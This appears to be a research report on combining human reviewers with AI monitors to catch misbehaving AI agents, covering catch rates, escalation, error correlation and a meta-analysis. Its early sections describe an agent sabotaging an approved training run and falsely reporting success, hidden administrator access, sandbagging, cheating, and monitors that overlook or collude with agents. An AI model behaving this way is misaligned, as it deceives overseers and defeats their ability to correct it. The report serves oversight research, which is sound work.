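# Do human reviewers and AI monitors together catch misbehaving AI better than AI monitors alone?

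## What is being compared, and how success is measured

AI developers now let language models work as agents that run commands, edit files and send messages over many steps, often with nobody watching each one. Agents sometimes do things developers don't want, and some of this is hidden, so developers run monitors, which are other AI models that read what an agent did and score how suspicious it looks. Many developers also have people review whether the agent misbehaved, hoping that humans and AI together will catch more than either would alone. Research on other decisions gives some reason to doubt this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Whether that holds for monitoring depends on what the human reviewer is asked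 to do and how success is measured.

### The misbehaviour at issue

The most serious kind of misbehaviour is sabotage. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 defines this as a model using its access inside an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, raising the risk of a later catastrophe. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated AI company. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as a research agent, objected to a training run that its managers had approved. It replaced the numbers the run was supposed to apply with a file of zeros, so the intended change never happened, and then reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted the swap only when the project lead asked direct questions.

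Scheming overlaps with sabotage, but the word points to the concealed purpose and not to the damage. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes it as "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda", where an aligned model is one that has the goals its developers intend. A typical test case comes from Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*: an agent with the job of adding a storage area to a company's cloud account also slips in a hidden route to administrator rights. (The researchers had told it to. Current models rarely scheme unprompted, so experiments have to plant the behaviour.)

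A model can cheat on a task without intending to deceive anyone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes hacking tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated target. Some models searched the internet for the solution instead. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat some of the time.

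The paper *AI Sandbagging* defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. In its experiments, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were prompted to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that misjudging what a model can do leads to wrong decisions about safety and policy. Unsafe code is the most ordinary kind of misbehavior on the list. For example, a login page that puts a visitor's input directly into a database command works in demonstrations but also lets an attacker read the database.

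### From a score to a flag

Storf and colleagues define a monitor as a language model together with a prompt. Their monitor reads the agent's trajectory, which consists of the user's requests, the agent's commands and the results of those commands. The researchers first remove the agent's written reasoning, which may be unreadable or may misrepresent how the agent reached its decision. The monitor writes a short analysis and then gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. AISI's monitor also reads the agent's reasoning, and it labels single actions as well as whole trajectories. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, ask the monitor for a yes-or-no verdict on misbehaviour and, in one version, a quotation from the trajectory as evidence.

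The developer chooses the minimum score at which a trajectory is flagged, and the same monitor can catch more or fewer sabotage attempts depending on that threshold. A threshold of 7 misses an attempt that scored 5. Lowering it to 5 catches that attempt but also flags every harmless trajectory that scored 5 or 6.

Four rates describe the result, and a table of invented counts is enough to define them. Suppose a monitor screens 10,000 trajectories.

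| | Truly bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The catch rate is the share of truly bad cases that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Yang and colleagues instead report the miss rate, the share of bad cases it doesn't flag, here 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad, here 80 of 278, or about 29%. So even with a false-alarm rate of only 2%, most of the flagged cases a reviewer opens will be harmless.

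Precision follows from the other three. With base rate b, catch rate c and false-alarm rate f,

precision = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

If bad cases are ten times rarer, at 0.1%, the same monitor has a precision of about 4%. If half of all cases are bad, as they are by design in the test sets of Storf and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues, its precision is 98%. The catch rates and false-alarm rates measured on these sets may carry over to real traffic if the real cases are similar, but the precision will not. Storf and colleagues expect scheming to be rare, so they tune their monitors to work at low false-alarm rates to avoid overwhelming the people who check the flags.

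Many experiments instead report accuracy, the share of all cases judged correctly. Accuracy is useful when good and bad cases are about equally common, but misleading when they are not. The monitor in the table is 97.8% accurate, yet a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, because only 1% of the cases are bad.

### Four ways to add a person

A person can improve on a monitor only when the person is right and the monitor is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines the "opportunity" as the share of such cases, and the "risk" as the share where the monitor is right and the person is wrong. The four common ways of dividing the work between person and monitor differ in how much opportunity and risk they allow.

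| Arrangement | What the person judges | Who has the last word | Monitor errors the person can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted review | Every case, with the monitor's output in view | The person | Missed cases and false alarms |
| Escalation | Flagged cases only | The person on flagged cases, the monitor on the rest | False alarms |
| Routing by confidence | Cases where the monitor is unsure | The monitor where it is confident, the person elsewhere | Both kinds, but only among the unsure cases |
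| Either-flags rule | Every case, without the monitor's output | Whichever of them raises a flag | Missed cases |

Assisted review gives the person the most power to help or harm, because they can overrule the AI's correct verdicts as well as its mistakes. Which happens depends on how much the person over-relies on the AI, following it when it is wrong, or under-relies on it, failing to follow it when it is right. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, a person made the final decision after input from an AI, so the average loss they found applies mostly to assisted review and is much weaker evidence about the other three arrangements.

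In escalation, the monitor screens everything and a person reviews only what it flags. Suppose a reviewer of the 278 flags in the table clears 190 of the 198 false alarms but also wrongly clears 5 of the 80 real cases. Precision rises from 29% to 90%, but the catch rate falls from 80% to 75%, and the 20 cases the monitor missed stay missed because the reviewer never sees them. At a given threshold, an escalation reviewer can therefore only lower the catch rate or leave it unchanged. A reviewer can still help raise it indirectly, because sifting out false alarms makes a lower threshold practical for the developer.

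Anthropic reported in February 2026 that, in its internal monitoring, a supervising model raised on the order of 10,000 flags a week on employees' use of the company's coding agent. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm, a summarising tool condensed the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 transcripts. By August, about 50 trajectories a week were reaching manual review, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company later extended the monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

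Under routing by confidence, the monitor settles the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a person. On a 1-to-10 score, it might settle everything at 1 to 3 and at 8 to 10, and pass on the cases in between. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) give the simplest version, which uses the AI's answer if its confidence is at or above a threshold and the human's answer otherwise. They choose the threshold on one part of the data and test it on another. The scheme depends on the AI's confidence being well calibrated, a condition set out in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). This means that about 90% of the answers an AI gives with 90% confidence should be right. Calibration is a particular worry for monitoring because a monitor may call well-disguised sabotage harmless with full confidence, and then no person sees it.

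Under the either-flags rule, the human reviewer and the AI monitor judge separately, and a flag from either is enough. Together they catch at least as much misbehavior as the better of the two would alone, and raise at least as many false alarms as whichever raises more alone. AISI's checks on its own test results come close to this rule, since its staff review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes and can also use the monitor.

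### Synergy, augmentation and a fair test

Vaccaro and colleagues distinguish two standards of success. Augmentation means that the person and the AI together do better than the person alone. Synergy means that they do better than whichever of the two is better alone. In one of the experiments they discuss, people sorted fake hotel reviews from real ones. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. The combination showed large augmentation but no synergy, since it was 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone.

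Studies of AI assistance often report augmentation, meaning that people do better with AI than without it. That measure is useful where the law or professional ethics already requires a human decision. But a developer with a monitor will run it anyway, and is choosing whether to pay for reviewers as well. To justify that expense, the combination has to beat the monitor alone, which augmentation doesn't show. Strictly, synergy also requires the combination to beat the reviewers alone. This matters when people are the better judges, because reviewers with a monitor could then outperform the monitor and still do worse than they would have by themselves.

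The main difficulty in testing fairly for synergy is the threshold, because changing it changes both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. Catch rates are therefore comparable only at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of bad cases at a 2% false-alarm rate, and adding a reviewer under the either-flags rule brings this to 88% at 5%. The reviewer may have contributed nothing, because the monitor alone might have reached 90% at 5% with a lower threshold. Comparing catch rates alone can also undervalue a reviewer. In the escalation example, the catch rate fell to 75%, but the false-alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.08%. If the monitor alone could get down to 0.08% only with a threshold so strict that it caught half the bad cases, the reviewer helped a great deal. How good a reviewer has to be to pass such a test can be calculated and depends on the arrangement.

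Both sides also have to judge the same cases, as in the matched items of Shi and colleagues; otherwise one side may have had an easier set. The proportion of bad cases matters too. Anthropic's coding agent usually asks its user to approve unfamiliar commands, and the company found this check weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. It explains that users stop being careful because nearly all such reviews turn up nothing malicious. Reviewers may well be more alert in an experiment where half the cases are bad than they would be on the job.

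The correct answers must come from a source other than the human reviewers and the AI monitor. If the reviewers' verdicts serve as the answer key, the monitor cannot score higher than the reviewers, and any sabotage that both miss counts as harmless. Storf and colleagues instead ran programs that checked whether the planted sabotage had succeeded.

The methods also differ in how much reviewer time they need. At five minutes a transcript, reading all 10,000 cases in the table takes about 830 hours, while reading only the 278 flagged ones takes about 23. Assisted review and the either-flags rule both require the full 830 hours, and the same money might buy a second monitor or wider coverage. Reviewer time can be hard to see in published human scores, because they often combine several people's answers. In Xu and colleagues' data, single participants were right on 43.5% of test items and majority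 votes on 49.9%, but the improvement required more readers. Shi and colleagues use the most common answer among three raters, but they record how long each item took, so the total time can be calculated.

### Other reasons to keep people involved

A developer might keep human reviewers even if they caught no misbehaviour that the AI monitors missed. Somebody may have to answer for a decision to shut an agent down or to release a model, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation. People may also be needed to decide what counts as misbehaviour. Xu and colleagues argue that judgments about whether a model's behaviour fits human intentions need grounding in what people want, especially in unfamiliar situations. In such cases the person sets the standard, so a catch rate can't be measured because there is no independent answer to check the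 person's judgment against.

Distrust of the monitor is more closely related to detection. Xu and colleagues warn that an AI overseer may share blind spots with the system it watches, and the two are often related models. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 to supervise agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic trusts its evaluator models mainly because people have spent dozens of hours reading their output. The risk of shared blind spots is a reason to audit the monitor from time to time, which requires only a sample of cases. Whether having a person review the daily stream of cases raises the catch rate at a given false-alarm rate is a separate question that only measurement can answer.

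## When a second judge can help: the theory

A human reviewer can improve on a monitor only by correcting its errors in cases where the reviewer has the last word. Shi and colleagues calculate the combined accuracy as the monitor's accuracy, plus the share of cases where the reviewer has the last word and corrects an error, minus the share where the reviewer has the last word and overturns a correct verdict. Suppose a monitor is right on 90 of 100 cases and a reviewer is right on 70, including 6 of the 10 the monitor gets wrong. If the reviewer has the last word on every case, they correct 6 errors but overturn 26 correct verdicts, so the total is 90 + 6 − 26 = 70. No way of choosing between their verdicts can get more than 96 cases right, which would require always knowing which of the two to trust. The reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't determine this maximum, because another reviewer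 who is also right on 70 cases might correct all 10 of the monitor's errors, or none.

Monitoring needs the same accounting done separately for bad and harmless cases, since a miss and a false alarm have different costs.

### Escalation and its break-even point

Under escalation, a bad case ends up flagged only if two things happen: the monitor flags it, and the reviewer who opens the flag upholds it. If the monitor catches a share c of bad cases and the reviewer upholds a share u of the true flags, then

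team catch rate = c × u.

A harmless case ends up flagged in the same two steps. If the monitor flags a share f of harmless cases and the reviewer wrongly upholds a share v of those false flags, then

team false-alarm rate = f × v.

Whether the reviewer is worth having depends on what the monitor alone would catch at the team's false-alarm rate.

In an invented example, a monitor screens 100,000 cases, of which 100 are bad. At a loose threshold, it catches 90% of the bad cases and flags 1% of the harmless ones. At a strict threshold, it catches 60% and flags 0.05%. The reviewer checks the cases flagged at the loose threshold and upholds 5% of the false flags.

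| | Bad cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone, loose | 90 | 999 | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| Monitor alone, strict | 60 | 50 | 60% | 0.05% | 55% |
| Loose, reviewer upholds 80% of true flags | 72 | 50 | 72% | 0.05% | 59% |
| Loose, reviewer upholds 60% of true flags | 54 | 50 | 54% | 0.05% | 52% |

The last three rows can be compared fairly because they have the same false-alarm rate. The reviewer who upholds 80% of true flags catches 12 more real cases than the strict monitor. The one who upholds 60% catches 6 fewer, so the developer would do better to raise the threshold and use no reviewer. If u is the share of true flags the reviewer upholds, the two options catch the same number when 90% × u = 60%, or u = two thirds. In general, to match the strict monitor, a reviewer has to uphold a share of true flags equal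 to the monitor's catch rate at the strict threshold divided by its catch rate at the loose one.

The share of true flags a reviewer must uphold to break even depends on the monitor as much as on the reviewer. If the strict monitor caught 80% instead of 60%, the reviewer would have to uphold 89% of true flags. So when a monitor improves most at low false-alarm rates, a reviewer who used to help can stop helping, even if their judgment hasn't changed. The break-even share also rises when the reviewer upholds more false flags. A reviewer who upholds 10% of them gives the team a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and if the monitor alone catches 66% at that rate, the reviewer must uphold 73% of true flags to break even. A reviewer who flips a coin over every flag gives the team a 45% catch rate at a 0.5% false-alarm rate, which is worse than the 60% the monitor catches alone even at its strict setting.

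The base rate doesn't appear in the break-even formula, but it affects how often the reviewer sees a real case. In the example, the reviewer opens 1,089 flags, which takes about 91 hours at five minutes each, and one flag in twelve is real. If bad cases were ten times rarer, the monitor would raise 9 true flags and roughly 1,000 false ones. The reviewer would still need to uphold two thirds of the true flags, but would see one only about every nine hours. Any tendency to dismiss flags too readily after hours of false ones lowers u, so the formula is useful only if the developer has measured u under those conditions.

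A developer also can't use a reviewer's general catch rate and false-alarm rate for u and v, because u and v describe behaviour on flagged cases, which are not a typical sample. The bad cases looked suspicious to the monitor and may look suspicious to a person for the same reasons, which would raise u. The harmless cases looked suspicious to the monitor too, which raises v. In escalation, it helps if the two judges agree about bad cases, provided they don't also agree about the false alarms.

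### Flagging what either judge finds

Under the either-flags rule, a reviewer helps catch more bad cases only by flagging ones the monitor missed. Suppose the same monitor, at its loose threshold, misses 10% of bad cases, and a reviewer who reads everything without seeing the monitor's output misses 40%. If the misses are independent, so that a case the monitor missed is no harder for the reviewer than any other bad case, both miss 10% × 40% = 4%, and together they catch 96%. If the errors are fully shared, the reviewer misses everything the monitor missed and some other cases too, so together they catch 90%, the same as the monitor alone.

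Most pairs of judges fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how often two AI judges accept the same false claim, and the algebra is the same for two judges who pass the same bad case. With miss rates m₁ and m₂,

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two judges' errors. It is 0 when one judge's miss makes the other's no more likely, and positive when their misses tend to coincide. In the example, a correlation of 0.1 lowers the team's catch rate from 96% to 94.5%, and 0.2 lowers it to about 93%. The correlation cannot go above roughly 0.4 here, because the reviewer misses so many more cases than the monitor that their misses can't all coincide. At that maximum, the reviewer misses everything the monitor misses, so adding the reviewer doesn't improve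 the catch rate.

Adding a reviewer also adds false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly flags 4% of harmless cases and the monitor 1%, and these errors are independent, the team flags just under 5%. Suppose the monitor alone could catch 95% of bad cases at that same false-alarm rate if its threshold were lowered. The team then does better only if the reviewer and monitor both miss less than 5% of the same bad cases, which requires the correlation between their misses to be under about 0.07. So adding a reviewer who catches 60% of bad cases unaided, and whose errors are nearly independent of the monitor's, may still help less than lowering the threshold. If the reviewer misses every bad case that the monitor misses, the team catches the same 90% as the monitor did at its original threshold, with at least four times the false alarms.

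### Why good confidence estimates are not enough

So far both judges have given a plain yes or no. They could instead give probabilities, and we could average these or go with the more confident judge. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no sensible rule for merging the probabilities is always safe, even when both judges are well calibrated.

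The theorem by Peng and colleagues makes four assumptions. Every case has one of two labels, such as bad or harmless. Success is measured by accuracy, the share of cases labelled correctly. Each judge is perfectly calibrated. A fixed rule turns the judges' probabilities into a verdict, without randomness or further knowledge of how the judges' errors are related. The rule need only be at least as accurate as the least accurate judge. Even so, the only rules that meet this requirement follow the same judge on every case, except when another judge is completely certain.

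An invented example based on their method shows how this can happen. We average the two probabilities and flag anything above 50%.

| Cases | Truth | Reviewer | Monitor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Harmless | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| 2 | Bad | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 7 | Bad | 100% | 70% | 85% |

Even when two judges are both calibrated, a reasonable rule such as averaging their probabilities can do worse than either judge alone. Suppose a reviewer and a monitor judge the same 12 cases. The reviewer gives a 40% chance of being bad to five cases, of which two are bad, and the monitor gives 70% to ten cases, of which seven are bad. Alone, the reviewer gets 10 of the 12 right and the monitor gets 9. Averaging flags all 12, including three harmless cases, so it also gets 9. If we add a second batch of 12 with the two judges' estimates swapped, each judge alone gets 19 of the 24 cases right,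 and the average gets 18.

The general proof works the same way. A rule that doesn't always follow one judge must overrule each judge at some combination of probabilities. For each judge, Peng and colleagues construct a batch of cases in which overruling that judge is a mistake. On that batch, the rule does worse than that judge and no better than the others. They then combine the batches. The construction is possible because calibration applies to all the cases to which a judge gives 70%, taken together, and doesn't guarantee anything about the smaller group where that judge gives 70% and the other gives 40%.

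That still leaves plenty of room for teamwork. The theorem denies a guarantee across every conceivable set of cases, and a rule that fails on a contrived set may do well on the cases a developer actually has. It also assumes ignorance of how the judges' errors fit together. Someone with labelled records of both judges on the 24 cases would notice that whenever one gives 40% and the other 70%, the case is harmless, and would get all 24 right. Independence is another way out, and it is what the old jury theorem of Condorcet relies on: a majority of jurors who are each right more often than not, and err independently, beats any one of them. The exception for certainty suggests a practical division of labour as well, in which one judge decides and the other steps in only for obvious errors. (Being very confident isn't enough for this, because a judge's 95% may be badly off on precisely the cases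 where the other judge disagrees.)

The measure of success also matters. If the judges give probabilities scored by squared error, simple averaging never does worse than the worse judge. Peng and colleagues leave open which other measures allow complementary gains, and their theorem covers accuracy, not the catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. For monitoring, the theorem is mainly useful as a warning against choosing a combining rule because it sounds sensible, without checking both judges on the same labelled cases.

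### How skilled and how different the person has to be

When such labelled cases exist, one can work out how much a second judge adds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, did this for image recognition. Their model treats each judge as producing a noisy score for every possible label. Write h for the strength of the person's signal and m for the machine's, meaning how far the score for the right label tends to stand out from the noise, and let ρ now be the correlation between the noise in the two scores. If both are equally noisy and the combination makes the best use of them, its strength S follows from

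S² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²).

When the person is weaker than the machine and ρ equals h/m, this works out to S = m, and the person adds nothing. A person with half the machine's signal strength is redundant at a correlation of 0.5. The closer the two are in skill, the more correlation they can tolerate. (Above that point the formula shows a gain again, but only because the best combination then counts the person's score *against* a label, using it to cancel noise in the machine's. No developer is likely to run a review team that way.)

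Steyvers and colleagues use a harder test than synergy as this report defines it. They ask whether a person and a machine together beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines, so the second judge has to help more than another judge of the kind already in use would. To measure the correlations, they had 145 people and five image-recognition networks label 1,200 photographs, each distorted to four different degrees. People also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The estimated correlation was around 0.4 between a person and a network, around 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two networks.

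With those values, the formula implies that a person can be only a little weaker than the machine and still be a better second judge than another machine. If a person and a machine correlate at 0.4 and two machines at 0.7, the person needs about four fifths of the machine's signal strength for the mixed pair to beat the two machines. If the person and the machine were uncorrelated, about two fifths would be enough. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found a "relatively narrow band" of skill differences in which mixed pairs came out ahead. In some conditions the weakest network, AlexNet, fell outside that band, and pairing a person with a second person worked better than pairing them with AlexNet.

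This model has two advantages that a developer may lack. A statistical procedure combines the scores, and it has learned from labelled examples how much to trust each judge. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) call synergy well documented when a procedure merges independent judgements like this, but much less understood when people see the AI's output and combine it with their own judgement in their heads.

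*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) models a decision maker who doesn't know how good an AI's signal is. If the signal is at least somewhat informative and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's, using the signal cautiously is certain to improve on the person's judgement alone. If the errors are positively correlated, improvement can be guaranteed only if the AI's signal is strong enough, and the person's judgement noisy enough, to outweigh the correlation. In the paper's forecasting data, the errors of people and language models were positively correlated.

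*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) examines how people in assisted review can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a reviewer notices that an agent deleted a log file, and the monitor's score is high because of the same deletion. The reviewer may treat the score as additional evidence. Seeing the score can't make a perfectly rational reviewer's decisions worse, since they could always ignore it, but it can for a reviewer who double-counts. In the model, when there is moderate overlap between what the person and the AI know, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. With high overlap, the assisted person is never the best choice, and as the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

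### Learning to defer

If the two judges are good at different things, one approach is learning to defer, which means training a system to decide, case by case, whether to give its own answer or pass the case to a person. The training data must contain the correct answer, the AI's verdict and the person's verdict for the same cases, so it supplies the joint information that the theorem of Peng and colleagues leaves out.

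Routing by confidence is cruder than learning to defer because it considers only how likely the AI is to be right, and not how likely the person is to be right on the same case. Suppose a monitor is right 85% of the time about suspicious emails and 55% of the time about obscure database changes, while reviewers are right 95% of the time about the emails and 50% of the time about the database changes. A rule that sends reviewers every case below 80% confidence would give them the database changes, where they are less accurate than the monitor, and keep the emails from them, where they are more accurate. A well-trained deferral system would send reviewers the emails and leave the database changes to the monitor.

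Confidence routing therefore works when people are more accurate than the AI on the cases where the AI is unsure. This was true of the fact-checking data in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where routing raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The largest possible gain again depends on how much the two judges' errors overlap. Shi and colleagues show that a perfect router beats the better judge by the share of cases where only the person is right or the share where only the AI is right, whichever is smaller. If each judge's accuracy stays the same, both shares shrink as the judges make more of the same errors.

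This approach is hard to apply to sabotage monitoring. Real examples are scarce, so the system would have to learn mostly from planted ones, and it may learn where people are good at spotting planted sabotage rather than real sabotage. Standard methods also treat the reviewer's skill as fixed, but reviewers improve with experience, and one who sees only the cases that an AI found hard may judge differently from one who sees the full mixture.

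### Shared blind spots

In every version of the theory so far, a less accurate person can improve on a more accurate monitor if the person's errors are different enough. There is reason to expect another AI's errors to be too similar, because language models learn from similar data by similar methods. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities rise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap in errors among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. The worry is that as monitors improve, developers will rely on them more, while the monitors' remaining failures will increasingly coincide.

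Those measurements come from models answering the same questions. Sabotage is deliberate, not a mistake, so the argument changes slightly. An agent that closely resembles its monitor may be good at predicting what the monitor will judge innocent.

A monitor could also be too lenient towards the agent. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models more often failed to report risky or incorrect actions when the action appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented it for review. Telling the monitor that the action came from the same model did not produce this effect by itself. The problem therefore seems partly avoidable, because a developer can start the monitor in a fresh conversation. A fresh conversation would not stop a monitor that shared a hidden aim with the agent from letting sabotage through on purpose, and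 tests of ordinary errors can't rule out that possibility.

People judge differently from AI models, and their errors seem to overlap less with the models' errors. Across the eight datasets of Shi and colleagues, the error correlation was 0.60 between two AI models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between a model and groups of three people. The groups were less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. The share of cases where only the people were right was relatively large on the deception tasks. A developer who chose Sonnet's partner by accuracy alone would have chosen Gemini, which corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors.

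### The case for a second monitor instead

A developer who wants a second judge whose errors are independent of the first monitor's could use a different AI instead of a person. A monitor from another company can read every case at any hour, for a small fraction of a reviewer's wages. If it is more accurate than a person, it can be just as useful even when its errors are less independent.

There is only weak evidence that a different AI's errors would be largely independent of the first judge's. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three leading models from different providers as judges. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, yet their average error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors overlapped about as much as those of judges from a single provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors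 stayed correlated even between language models and a different type of AI judge.

Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 15 openly available models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This can happen because, under their formula, shared errors depend on each judge's error rate as well as on the correlation, and a more different partner may also be less accurate. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested monitors that look for hidden flaws in code and found no advantage in a partner from another model lineage once skill was equal. Earlier work,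 though, had found that a varied panel can beat one stronger monitor at similar cost.

A second AI monitor can still add more than a person, even if its errors are more correlated with the first monitor's, because it may be more accurate. The monitor in the earlier example misses 10% of bad cases. If a second monitor also misses 10%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both miss about 6%, so the pair catches 94% under the either-flags rule. Adding the reviewer who misses 40% instead would catch 96% if the reviewer's errors were independent of the monitor's, but less than the two monitors catch once the correlation passes about 0.14. The second monitor also adds at most one percentage point of false alarms, compared with the reviewer's four. The correlation of 0.56 comes from judging the quality of answers and may be quite different for sabotage. The 0.41 that Shi and colleagues measured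 can't be used here either, because their people and models were about equally accurate, unlike the monitor and reviewer here.

Reading time is also a reason to use both a second monitor and a human reviewer. The reviewer's independence is most useful on the cases that the first monitor passed, but in the running example that means reading almost 99,000 cases to find ten bad ones. A second monitor could check them all and send the ones it flags to the reviewer. If the two monitors' false alarms are independent, the figures above give about 1,000 extra flags, which would take the reviewer a little over 80 hours to read and would include four of the ten missed cases. The reviewer would still have to uphold those four flags, and the six cases that both monitors missed would not be caught unless somebody also read cases that no monitor flagged.

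## What pooled experiments on human-AI decisions found

Theory can't settle how people behave once they have an AI's verdict in front of them. Researchers have tested this in hundreds of experiments, mostly on tasks unrelated to monitoring, such as recognising images or predicting prices. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pools the ones that allow a test for synergy. (A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise ones.)

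### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 met their criteria. These contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, because many experiments tested several kinds of AI assistance or used several measures of success. Each paper had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together.

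The experiments used many different scales, from the percentage of images labelled correctly to quality ratings out of seven. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the spread between participants:

g = (team's average − baseline's average) / standard deviation.

The baseline is people alone for augmentation, and either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better, for synergy. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the team averages 70% against a baseline of 75%, g is −0.5 before the correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

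Average synergy was −0.23 and average augmentation was +0.64. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the team would score about 2 points below its better member and about 6 points above people alone. The averages differ a good deal between kinds of experiment.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Synergy (95% interval) | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | +0.64 |
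| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | +0.74 |
| People better alone | 121 | +0.46 (+0.28 to +0.65) | +0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 (−0.09 to +0.48) | +0.52 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 132 | −0.53 (−0.76 to −0.31) | +0.56 |
| Choice among several categories | 180 | +0.11 (−0.17 to +0.39) | +0.70 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options or give a number. *Humans and AI* (2024), MIT Sloan's press statement on the study, gives classifying deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing medical cases as examples. In a creation task, people produce something open-ended, such as a summary or an image. Results were significantly better for creation tasks than for decision tasks, but the average gain on creation tasks could easily be due to chance because it is based on only 34 effect sizes.

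The results differed most by whether people or the AI performed better alone. Human-AI teams outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in experiments where people were better, but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

For a developer who already runs a monitor, the relevant comparison is between the human-AI team and the AI alone. Across all the experiments, the team did better by an average of 0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to +0.62. That average combines a loss of 0.53 where the AI was better than people with a gain of 2.20 where people were better, so a developer can infer little from it about a particular monitor. The developer would first need to find out whether the monitor or the human reviewers are more accurate.

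The results also vary widely within these groups. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation in synergy reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. The true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss. Decision tasks showed a loss on average, but among those scored by accuracy, the human-AI team beat both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons.

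The average is fairly stable. It stays between −0.28 and −0.19 when any single paper is left out, and the usual checks found no sign that journals had favoured one kind of synergy result, though they did find signs of this for augmentation. The method tilts the comparison slightly against teams, because the baseline is the higher of two measured scores and sometimes a score is higher only by luck.

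Several design choices made no detectable difference to synergy. Average synergy was −0.25 in experiments that showed people an explanation of the AI's answer and −0.21 in those that didn't. It was slightly better when people saw the AI's confidence (−0.12) than when they didn't (−0.29), but the difference could be chance. Synergy was no higher for experts than for non-experts, and about the same for crowdworkers as for other participants. A developer therefore can't assume that hiring specialists, or having the monitor explain its score, will make synergy positive.

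Average synergy rose with the year of publication, from −0.56 in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to about zero in 2022 and +0.11 in the first half of 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can oversee AI systems, notes that the later studies alone show no overall effect in either direction. The rise could mean that researchers were learning to design better teams. They may also have moved to tasks where people were stronger, since teams' advantage over the AI alone rose in the same years.

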